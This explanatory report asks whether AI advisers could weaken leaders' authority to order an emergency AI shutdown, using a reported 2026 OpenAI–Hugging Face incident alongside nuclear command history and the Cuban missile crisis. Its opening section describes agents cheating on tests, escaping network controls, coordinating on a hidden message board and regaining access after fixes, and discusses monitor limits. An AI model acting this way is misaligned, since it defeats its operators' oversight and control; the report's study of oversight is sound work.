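# Could AI advisers erode the human authority needed to order an emergency AI shutdown?

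## What is an emergency shutdown decision, and where do AI advisers enter it?

An emergency shutdown decision is a choice, made at short notice, about whether to stop an AI system, disconnect it or cut off access to it because it may be doing serious harm. A company's head of security can make such a decision about the company's own models. In a grave case, it may fall to a minister, president or prime minister. Suppose officials tell a head of government that an AI system may be out of its operators' control, and that she has perhaps an hour to decide whether to have it stopped. Her staff prepared the briefing she reads with another AI system, which sorted the incoming reports, summarised them and drafted the list of options. She may not know that they used AI, and both systems may come from the same company.

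Governments have begun to use AI for this kind of work, and relying on it could weaken or distort a leader's willingness and ability to order a shutdown. It could also strengthen both, because a leader who learns of a danger six hours sooner, and with a clearer account of it, is better placed to act than one who waits for human staff to read through the logs.

An AI adviser is an AI system that informs or recommends but has no formal power to decide. A shutdown order is an instruction, given in an emergency by someone with the authority to do so, to stop or disconnect an AI system or cut off access to it. The emergency most often considered is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily regain it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the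 research organisation RAND, defines loss of control more narrowly, as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The wider definition is more useful here because a leader has to decide before anyone knows how bad the consequences will be.

Shutdown became a live political issue in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got round the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the episode mainly to agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) that were looking for ways to cheat on their tests. Two staff members of the evaluation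 organisation METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 agents took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to "a significant security incident", and the company later called it a warning shot for the world. Within days two members of Congress had introduced a bill to let the government order such a model shut down, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The known damage was modest, and the decision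 to stop the models lay with OpenAI's own staff, not with any government.

### The decision step by step

A shutdown decision has six steps: detecting the problem, assessing it, drawing up options, giving the order, carrying it out, and checking that it worked. The July incident involved most of these steps at the scale of a company, so it is a useful guide to where an AI adviser might take part.

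OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. On 12 May, an agent left the first note for other agents on an internal service. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. Heavy agent activity then caused an outage on 4 July, but the people who dealt with it did not recognize the significance of the earlier finding. They opened a security incident and closed the holes they knew of, and the tests resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that an attacker it could not identify had broken in.

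Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which language models sort security data to separate real signals from daily noise. A correlation between several such signals exposed the break-in. A national warning centre could use an AI adviser in the same way to sort far more material than any human staff could, but the adviser's sorting would also determine which signals no human ever looks at.

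After the alarm, responders assess what is happening, how far it has spread, and whether it is still going on. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours, where the usual methods would have taken days. That time saving is the strongest evidence from the incident in favor of AI advice in an emergency, although the estimate is the company's own.

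In the same episode, Hugging Face first turned to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the material contained real attack commands. Its staff then ran the analysis on the company's own machines using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run). They did not yet know which model had driven the attack, so they could not rule out that a model they had consulted was closely related to it. A government in that position would need answers to two questions that few people ask outside an emergency: whether its AI adviser will work on this kind of material, and whether the adviser shares a maker or an underlying model with the system under suspicion.

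The next step is to list the options, and there are more of them than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. In practice, DW explained, a company would disable or throttle several technical processes. In July OpenAI stopped the test runs under way, quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and delayed other training runs. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of the month that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. A government might have further options, such as asking for a slowdown, cutting one system's network connection, or withdrawing a model from some users but not others. An AI adviser can draft a list of options in minutes and estimate the cost of each. Whoever drafts the list has some influence over the decision, because a leader in a hurry will seldom pick an option that isn't on it.

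Rules fixed in advance would limit that influence, but few exist. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation among companies' published safety frameworks. A leader therefore has to set her own action threshold under pressure. This is the probability of danger above which acting is better than waiting. Her estimate of the actual danger will come largely from the briefing. If her threshold is one in five, and the AI adviser's summary leads her to put the danger at one in ten when a fair reading of the reports would give three in ten, she will wait, even though nobody has argued against a shutdown.

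Only a human with authority can give the order, but an AI adviser can find the legal power for it, draft the text and recommend delay. The people who then carry out the order, whom the leader will probably never meet, are engineers at the company, data centre operators and perhaps customers who have built the model into their own systems. DW noted that even if a law gave the government this power, the government would still depend on the companies' cooperation. Earlier delays can also make a shutdown harder to carry out. On the day OpenAI's alert went off, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system has taken control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

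The last step is to check that the order worked, and OpenAI's experience suggests that this check matters. On 8 July the company finished rebuilding the service that the agents had misused, having revoked their credentials and tightened access. That same day, agents found a new way onto the internet and set up their message board again. The intrusion into Hugging Face began within the week. An AI adviser could be useful here, because checking means reading a lot of logs for small signs of continued activity. OpenAI is putting more computing power into AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning. But it reports that it used hindsight from its investigation to make those monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and it is unclear how well they would catch something that nobody has yet thought to look for.

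### Formal and practical authority

These steps involve two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the legal or organisational right to give an order. Practical authority is the ability to use that right, which requires knowing enough, daring to decide, and being obeyed in time. A president may have the legal power to stop a system and still fail to stop it because the warning never arrived, the advice made action look reckless, or the engineers who received the order waited for confirmation.

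OpenAI's managers had full formal authority over their own models throughout May, June and July. For most of that time they lacked the knowledge that would have led them to use that authority, although some of it existed elsewhere in the company. In OpenAI's account, people and process failed, and no misleading AI adviser was involved. Human organisations already lose warnings without AI involvement, so the case against AI advisers has to show that they would make this problem worse.

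When a staff officer starts using a chatbot to summarise reports, no statute changes, so the leader keeps the same formal authority to order a shutdown. But her practical authority depends on what she knows and how sure she feels, and an AI adviser can affect both at every step before the order.

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm, which warns of a danger that does not exist, or through a missed alarm, when it gives no warning of a real danger, as in the weeks when OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another while the tests went on. Setting any filter, human or machine, to pass on more warnings produces more false alarms, and setting it to pass on fewer produces more missed alarms. For a shutdown order, missed alarms are also harder to notice. A leader who receives a false alarm can doubt it, ask for the raw reports or telephone someone, but she has no claim to question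 if no warning reaches her.

### What leaders and their staffs already ask of AI systems

There is real evidence that leaders consult AI systems and that their staffs use them for serious work, so this concern cannot be dismissed as speculation. But the evidence is uneven, and much of the most striking part comes from anonymous sources.

The best-known case is Donald Trump's use of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. TIME reported it on 1 October 2026 in an interview and profile, *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), and *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduced the relevant passage the same day. According to TIME, Musk came to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a meeting that neither man made public, and Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked how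 Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok's reply described Maduro as repressive and deeply unpopular and predicted that many Venezuelans would celebrate. The following month Trump ordered the operation to seize Maduro, people celebrated in the streets, and Trump came away thinking that Grok was ingenious.

TIME attributes Grok's answer to an unnamed official who was present, and Trump's impression of it to unnamed officials. Even if every detail is right, the passage does not show that the answer influenced the decision. Trump was already using force against Venezuela, and he had asked about the public reaction, not about whether to go ahead. The president's trust in Grok reportedly rose after its forecast came true, which may matter more for an eventual shutdown. But a single correct forecast about an unpopular ruler is weak evidence of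 how the same system would perform on a harder question.

In response to the story, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia sent Trump a letter on 28 October asking whether he had in fact sought Grok's advice on official business (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They told him that all prompts he and his staff had given chatbots in the course of official duties, and all the answers, belonged to the United States and that the law required him to preserve them. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) notes that they also asked for a briefing by 11 November. The timing was political, as the letter became public days before the midterm elections and both men stood to chair their committees if the Democrats won the House.

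The letter is solid evidence that members of Congress demanded the records, but it provides no independent evidence about the conversation, because it relies on TIME's unnamed official. It also raises the concern that the owner of an AI adviser may have a stake in the decision, which TIME's passage does not mention. Raskin and Garcia cited Musk's large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies, and an occasion in 2025 when Musk had Grok altered to stop answers he considered politically correct. They were writing about foreign policy, but the concern is stronger for a shutdown, because the company that makes the adviser may also make the system the leader is considering stopping, or compete with the company that does.

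A much smaller episode in Britain is better documented. On 13 November 2026, a fellow passenger on a train to Cardiff photographed an aide to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, using ChatGPT on the draft of a party conference speech. The aide wanted to know how to make it "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd (2026), in *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’*. A Downing Street spokesperson did not deny it. AFP's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026) quotes the reply that the aide had sought feedback on an existing speech. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) adds that, by the government's account, none of the suggestions went into the version Burnham gave. The stakes were low, but the episode shows that AI advice can come near a leader through an aide, even if the leader never uses a chatbot. The public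 learned of it only because another passenger happened to be sitting nearby.

Military staffs use AI far more heavily. The Pentagon has said that the US military is fast becoming an "AI-first fighting force", DW reported. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August 2026 that AI had sped up the gathering and analysis of intelligence, allowing missions that would have been impossible years ago. In the same remarks, reported in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), he warned that adversaries with simple AI tools were wearing down military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. A leader deciding on a shutdown may therefore get the warning sooner and find it harder to believe. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) found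 caution about AI among other senior officers while the administration pressed for faster adoption.

The speed of that adoption is less well documented. An anonymous official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Defense Department had put a version of Google's Gemini into use within four days of its commercial release. The official offered this as proof that the military still had the best models despite the government's order to drop Claude, Anthropic's model. If this is true, the department may also be able to replace a model quickly, which would reduce its dependence (being unable to work normally, or judge a situation, without a given AI system). But four days is very little time to learn where a model goes wrong.

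An incident from the spring of 2026 illustrates how AI advice can go wrong. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The military planned to intercept the vessel, according to four unnamed sources in the CNN report, cited in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). Raskin and Garcia's letter says that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo.

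People caught this false alarm, which counts in favour of human checks. It still came close, because the chatbot's error entered at the bottom of the staff chain and looked like an ordinary intelligence report by the time it reached the officers who planned the interception. A reader would not necessarily have known that there was machine output to be sceptical about. Slashdot's headline about a near-war goes further than the reporting, and no one can say how China would have responded.

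The evidence is less clear for the strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026, which killed an estimated 120 children. Raskin and Garcia cited a Bloomberg investigation that partly blamed overreliance on AI. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the official investigators instead stressed that others had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that computer systems did not exchange data. Both explanations could be true, since staff who rely on automated target lists may well read fewer notes. But the investigators' findings, as The Decoder gives them, do not show that AI advice misled a commander, and better software might have drawn attention to the analyst's warning.

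A South Korean journalist asked Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI governance, how anyone could tell whether a president was still in control or was merely endorsing a machine's conclusion. In her published answers, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026), she replied that there is no simple way to monitor whether AI is being used well. She argued that the more powerful the person, the more it matters that a network of others holds that power to account. She also cautioned that a chatbot may list sources that had no part in producing its answer, so someone has to check them. For hard questions she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries, much as she would ask several people with different training. In a shutdown, such checks have to fit into the hour or so that the leader has, and a second model helps little if it comes from the same developer as the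 first.

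## How does nuclear command keep the decision with a human leader?

For eighty years, the United States has tried to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president. Only the president may order their use, and no law requires the president to consult anyone first. But a president deciding under attack will know only what satellites, computers and duty officers have passed on, and will choose mostly from plans that other people wrote in advance. Declassified documents can partly show how much practical authority this formal power gives the president.

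### Truman takes control

Harry Truman did not at first control the use of the atomic bomb. At a briefing on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after he became president, he read a memo by General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build it. According to Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons*, a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, Groves took for granted that the United States would use the bomb on Japan. In July Groves drafted the order for the attacks, which the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved. It called for a first bomb after about 3 August, weather permitting, and for more as soon as they were ready, so nobody had to consult the president again between Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, adds that Truman knew of the plan and favoured it but never positively ordered the use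 of the bombs, and that he may not have expected the second so soon after the first.

Truman could have stopped the attacks, but only by interrupting a plan already under way, and Groves's memo did not include that as a choice. Groves later described the president's role as "noninterference".

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a way to stop their use. Truman interrupted the plan on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves had just told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready in about a week, and Marshall wrote back that no one was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Early that day, Japan had offered to surrender, which probably influenced Truman, but he also told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

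The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons rests on policy, custom and the constitutional role of commander-in-chief. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took the weapons away from the army and gave them to a civilian commission. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the White House declared that by law only the president could authorise the use of the bomb. But Wellerstein points out that the Act does not mention use, and reserves to the president only the power to transfer weapons from the commission to the armed forces. Truman kept control by not transferring them. The bombs of the time had no locks, so whoever held one could set it off, and he told his defence secretary in July 1948 that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choosing the moment. In September 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy,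 adopted guidance known as NSC-30, which left the decision to the chief executive, "when he considers such decision to be required".

Truman and his successors guarded this freedom even against close allies. In 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, tried to get a written promise that Truman would consult him before considering a nuclear strike, and Truman refused. In 1962 the United States and Britain declared that they would consult their NATO partners, but only "if time permits".

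### Predelegation, locks and the always/never dilemma

Lack of time also led Dwight Eisenhower to delegate some of the decision. In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning of an attack and no quick way to get an order from the president to the forces. Eisenhower suggested to his advisers that a field commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack would use every weapon at hand. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 went further, allowing certain commanders to authorise nuclear use in response to a major attack if they could not reach the president or had no time to. Giving subordinates permission in advance to act under stated conditions, without a fresh order, is called predelegation.

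Eisenhower worried about how much latitude he was granting and stayed closely involved in the drafting. His successors' advisers worried more. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders code-named "Furtherance" called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the country, regardless of which of them had attacked. Lyndon Johnson had the orders rewritten in October 1968 after the advisers present unanimously recommended it. Later administrations kept narrowing such permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992.

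In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, former National Security Council official Pranay Vaddi said that a nuclear weapon should never go off without authorisation and should always work when the president wants it to. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one goal usually weakens the other. Predelegating launch authority to commanders makes retaliation more certain if an attack kills the president, but it also makes it easier for a frightened commander to start a war by mistake. Locks have the opposite effect. If the unlocking codes travel with the president's order, a rogue crew can't launch without them, but a loyal crew can't launch either if the order never arrives. American missile submarines were long technically able to fire after losing contact with Washington, and the Pentagon didn't finish installing the coded devices that removed this ability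 until 1997.

The United States was able to give up predelegation partly because warning and communications had improved so much. Those improvements also changed the purpose of sole authority. Truman had wanted it in order to keep the weapons from being used, but by the later Cold War its main justification was that one person can decide faster than several. Wellerstein also lists the argument that if a launch needed several people's consent, an enemy might hope to block it by killing one of them.

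### A launch decision under attack

Land-based missiles would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and submarine-launched missiles could take less, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Much of that time would pass before the president could use it.

Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost immediately and send the data to three command centres: NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Machines shape the decision from the start. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, and Hart and Goldwater described the constant difficulty of making the system sensitive enough to detect every launch without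 overwhelming the people who use it.

Within minutes, teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report the launch to their commanders and state how confident they are that it is an attack. A conference call begins among duty officers, and steadily more senior people join. The people on the call judge whether and when the president needs to join, though in a sudden massive attack they would probably connect him immediately. Ground radars provide an independent check because they track the missiles themselves rather than their heat, but they may not detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes after launch. The president may have to choose before the radar data arrives. Knight-Boyle cites expert estimates that he would have less than ten minutes in all.

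The commander of Strategic Command would then brief the president on the options. A military aide who follows the president everywhere carries a briefcase containing a "black book" of prepared strikes. Planners, lawyers and target specialists build these from guidance that the president has approved, often long before, and revise them continually. The book was a thick set of war plans until Jimmy Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision, and staff cut it down to a short menu. This let the president choose within a few minutes, but it also left more of the choice to the people who wrote the menu. The president may also wait or ask for another option, though planners could improvise only a small strike in time.

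If the president decides to strike, he reads out a code from a card to prove who he is. The Pentagon centre turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It can transmit this within a minute. Launch crews check the codes against a card in their safe, then turn their keys. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so the order would go through even if the other three crews refused. The land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrived, submarines would be ready after about 15, and nobody can recall a missile in flight.

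The hurry comes as much from a policy choice, launch on warning, as from physics. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The land-based missiles sit in fixed silos whose locations an enemy knows, so a president who waits may lose them. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that this arrangement pushes presidents towards launching. If they are right, the people who design a command system can make refusal look dangerous even when the leader keeps every legal power to refuse. Perry and the analyst Bruce Blair have proposed that the United States instead plan to absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards.

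Vaddi thinks AI might give the president more time for a prudent decision by detecting an attack sooner or combining the data faster and more accurately than people can. He also expects it could recommend options, for instance by pointing out targets that other strikes have already destroyed. Faster detection would strengthen a president's practical authority. Recommendations could help too, but they might also weaken that authority, because they would let a machine's judgement shape a list of options that is already short.

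### Officials who tried to slow a president

A president can also start the process when no attack is in progress. The steps are much the same, but no incoming missile limits the time to decide, and former officials see that as a safeguard. General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have begun by asking what was happening and why the president was talking about nuclear weapons at all. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but crews in underground bunkers would not know why an order had been given, so any refusal would have to come from a handful of senior officers. Wellerstein was not much reassured by experts' 2017 Senate testimony, which seemed to him to reveal no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insists.

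Two senior officials tried to create such a procedure on their own. In 1974, worried by Richard Nixon's erratic behaviour, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon gave a nuclear launch order. The evidence is weaker than the story's fame suggests, because Knight-Boyle's source is a 2014 newspaper obituary rather than a written instruction. Schlesinger probably could not have enforced the procedure either. Wellerstein concludes, partly from Perry's statements, that the defence secretary is mainly an adviser on nuclear use and that a determined president could bypass him.

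The second case is better documented and more disputed. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became alarmed by Donald Trump's behaviour around the end of his first term, especially after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not planning an attack, and he advised officers in the nuclear chain of command to call him if an order came from the president. Milley defended his conduct before a House committee that September. The dispute is over whether he reminded officers of normal procedure, under which the president's advisers join the call, or added a step that no president had approved.

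Neither man changed the president's formal authority, and Knight-Boyle notes that subordinates had no duty to follow either request. Yet if officers had telephoned and waited, the president's practical authority would have shrunk. Many people will be glad of that in these two cases, but the same informal delay would be just as effective against a sound order, and the president might not learn of it until he asked why nothing had happened. Wellerstein also thinks the familiar picture of a mad president giving an order out of the blue is a poor guide to the danger. In his view, the danger also includes bad judgement in a crisis, encouraged by bellicose advisers, which no officer further down would recognise as a reason to disobey.

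### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In 1979 and 1980, the warning system gave several false alarms of attack. Command posts evaluated alarms at three levels. A missile display conference linked the duty officers, a threat assessment conference added senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and only a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. Officers called four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, but they had never called a missile attack conference.

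One of the four concerned real missiles, which the Soviet Union test-fired from near the Kuril Islands in March 1980. The first projection of one track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that he joined the call within a minute and that it ended after five minutes, when the missiles came down in Kamchatka.

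The alarm of 9 November 1979 was the most convincing. A simulated attack meant for testing got into the live display at NORAD, which automatically passed it to the other command centres. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that operators saw the signature of an all-out Soviet strike on command centres, bombers and missiles, and could not attribute it to a local glitch. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president on board.

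*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified papers, includes Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter of a false missile warning. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and detected none. The command centres at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from some of the sensors. Their officers noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds, and the threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that test software had moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain, and that NORAD never reproduced the exact failure. This corrects the account the press heard, that somebody had loaded the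 wrong tape.

It is less certain how far up the warning went. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski took a call at three in the morning, heard first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute from ringing Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The story is second-hand, and Gates may have confused two events. Five weeks earlier, at four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon had telephoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, about a missile off the coast of Oregon, but the radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

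The next failure, early on 3 June 1980, was cruder. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles and, eighteen seconds later, many more. Its officers called NORAD, which saw nothing because it had no display of what it was sending out. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines.

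Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that officers recognised the error within two or three minutes. The sensors had detected no launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater explain as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the conference rules, a command aircraft in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for its cause, and some crews started their engines again. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers resolved this second alert without a threat assessment conference.

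Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had judged correctly what the machines got wrong. Warrior Maven, a defence website, has used their report to argue that later talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated. Hart and Goldwater's conclusion holds for these errors, since officers caught each one within minutes and took no step that they could not reverse. But the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the officers might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser at the time, complained of "complacency" about false alerts, which were not rare. A run of false alarms can also make a real attack easier to miss, and Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the controllers could have dealt with one if stray data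 had come just before it.

As part of the repairs, NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and installed a display of its own outgoing traffic. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's version with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it describes a secure telephone link that let one centre override a false computer signal at another. The senators also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was happening separate from the job of responding to it. Some of these changes did not last or did not go deep enough. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, had already traced the computer system's weaknesses to bad management. In 1985 GAO found that false events were still occurring and that the computers at different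 centres still did not process data identically.

Duty officers caught all of these errors, and the president's sole authority played no part. The officers had a second source of information that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and they had the training and standing to say that the screen was wrong. A president who could see only NORAD's display would have had full legal authority but no way to tell a test from a war. According to *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (Odom, 1978), Carter, a former naval officer with an engineer's training, seems not to have known about some of the weaknesses of the satellites on which his warning depended.

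Vaddi believes that better design has made the old kinds of false alarm much less likely. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, is more concerned about a new kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he expects AI to spread through the intelligence and conventional military systems that feed nuclear decisions, even if governments keep their pledges that a human will decide on nuclear use. Leaders may then not know that AI has shaped the information they see. An error in a fluent written assessment would probably resemble the coherent false attack of November 1979 more than the scattered twos of June 1980. Officers could expose it only if they still had the sensor data to check it against.

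## How did Kennedy keep hold of the decision in the Cuban missile crisis?

John F. Kennedy had thirteen days to deal with the Cuban missile crisis, far longer than the duty officers of 1979 and 1980, who had minutes to work out whether a warning was real. On 16 October 1962 he learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw them. This time the warning was true, and Kennedy and his advisers argued about how to respond. Several of the advisers, and at times most of them, pressed him to attack, but he kept putting it off.

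The evidence is unusually good because Kennedy secretly recorded his meetings with these advisers, a group that became known as the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. According to Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, nobody else in the room knew about the tapes, except possibly the president's brother Robert, the attorney general. The advisers therefore spoke freely, but Kennedy knew that later generations might hear the tapes. The foreword to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that every transcript is an imperfect abstract of what people said, and in places it is hard to tell who is speaking.

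### Air strike or blockade

On the first evening Kennedy leaned towards an attack. In *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the historians Naftali and Zelikow quote him saying he did not want to give up the idea of "just knocking out these missile bases". He thought a small strike would be easier to defend politically than a large one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, wanted a large strike of 700 to 1,000 flights a day for five days, which would also hit aircraft, airfields, radars and anti-aircraft missiles. That afternoon they had agreed they would rather do nothing than hit only the missile bases.

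The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, described a course between diplomacy and attack. The United States would blockade Cuba against further offensive weapons, watch the island openly from the air, and threaten the Soviet Union itself if Cuba made a move. McNamara said this had major defects, but he thought any direct attack on Cuba would almost certainly bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world. The air force could have been ready to strike by Saturday 20 October. If Kennedy had needed to choose on that first evening, he would probably have chosen an air strike of some kind.

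The advisers did at least question the intelligence. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, how anyone knew what these missiles were and how far they could fly. Carter replied that everyone had accepted the specifications. Bundy said he knew that, but "I don't know how we know." Carter then cited Soviet test firings, comparisons with American missiles and a secret source, and admitted that he would have to call in the analysts for a full account. McNamara had spent part of the day trying and failing to prove that these were not medium-range missiles. A leader reading a fluent summary could ask the same question, provided that someone within reach could answer it.

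By the night of 18 October most of the group had moved towards a blockade. The next morning Kennedy met the Chiefs for 45 minutes (full transcript in Naftali and Zelikow, 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). He began by giving his own view of the problem, which centred on Berlin, where Western forces held half the city, deep inside Communist East Germany. If the United States attacked Cuba, he said, the Soviets would probably take Berlin, leaving him no option but to fire nuclear weapons. If he imposed a blockade, they might blockade Berlin in return. If he did nothing, they would finish the missiles and then put pressure on him over Berlin anyway.

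The Chiefs all recommended military action, but their arguments differed. General Maxwell Taylor, their chairman, conceded that a strike might miss some of the missiles and would damage America's alliances, but he thought that failing to respond would weaken American credibility in Berlin. Curtis LeMay of the air force saw no choice except direct attack. He called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" and expected no Soviet reprisal if Kennedy made clear that he would fight for Berlin. Kennedy answered that the Soviets would have to respond if he destroyed their missiles and killed a lot of Russians. George Anderson of the navy said that a blockade would leave the weapons already in Cuba untouched and give the Soviets time to ready them. Earle Wheeler of the army thought that combining a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion carried the lowest risk.

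David Shoup of the marines pointed out that far more Soviet missiles had been aimed at the United States from Russia for months, and that nobody had attacked Russia. He still concluded that if Kennedy wanted to remove the threat, he must go in with full force. Kennedy used the comparison with Russia against the others, saying that the missiles in Cuba added to the danger but did not create it.

Kennedy plainly preferred the blockade when he met the Chiefs, and Wheeler remarked as much to his colleagues after the president had left. But the History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* oversimplifies when it maintains that Kennedy met them to announce his decision, not to consult them. Naftali and Zelikow think he came away less sure of the blockade. Bundy had switched overnight from favoring no action to favoring a surprise air strike, and according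 to Bundy's private record, Kennedy asked him that morning to keep the strike option open.

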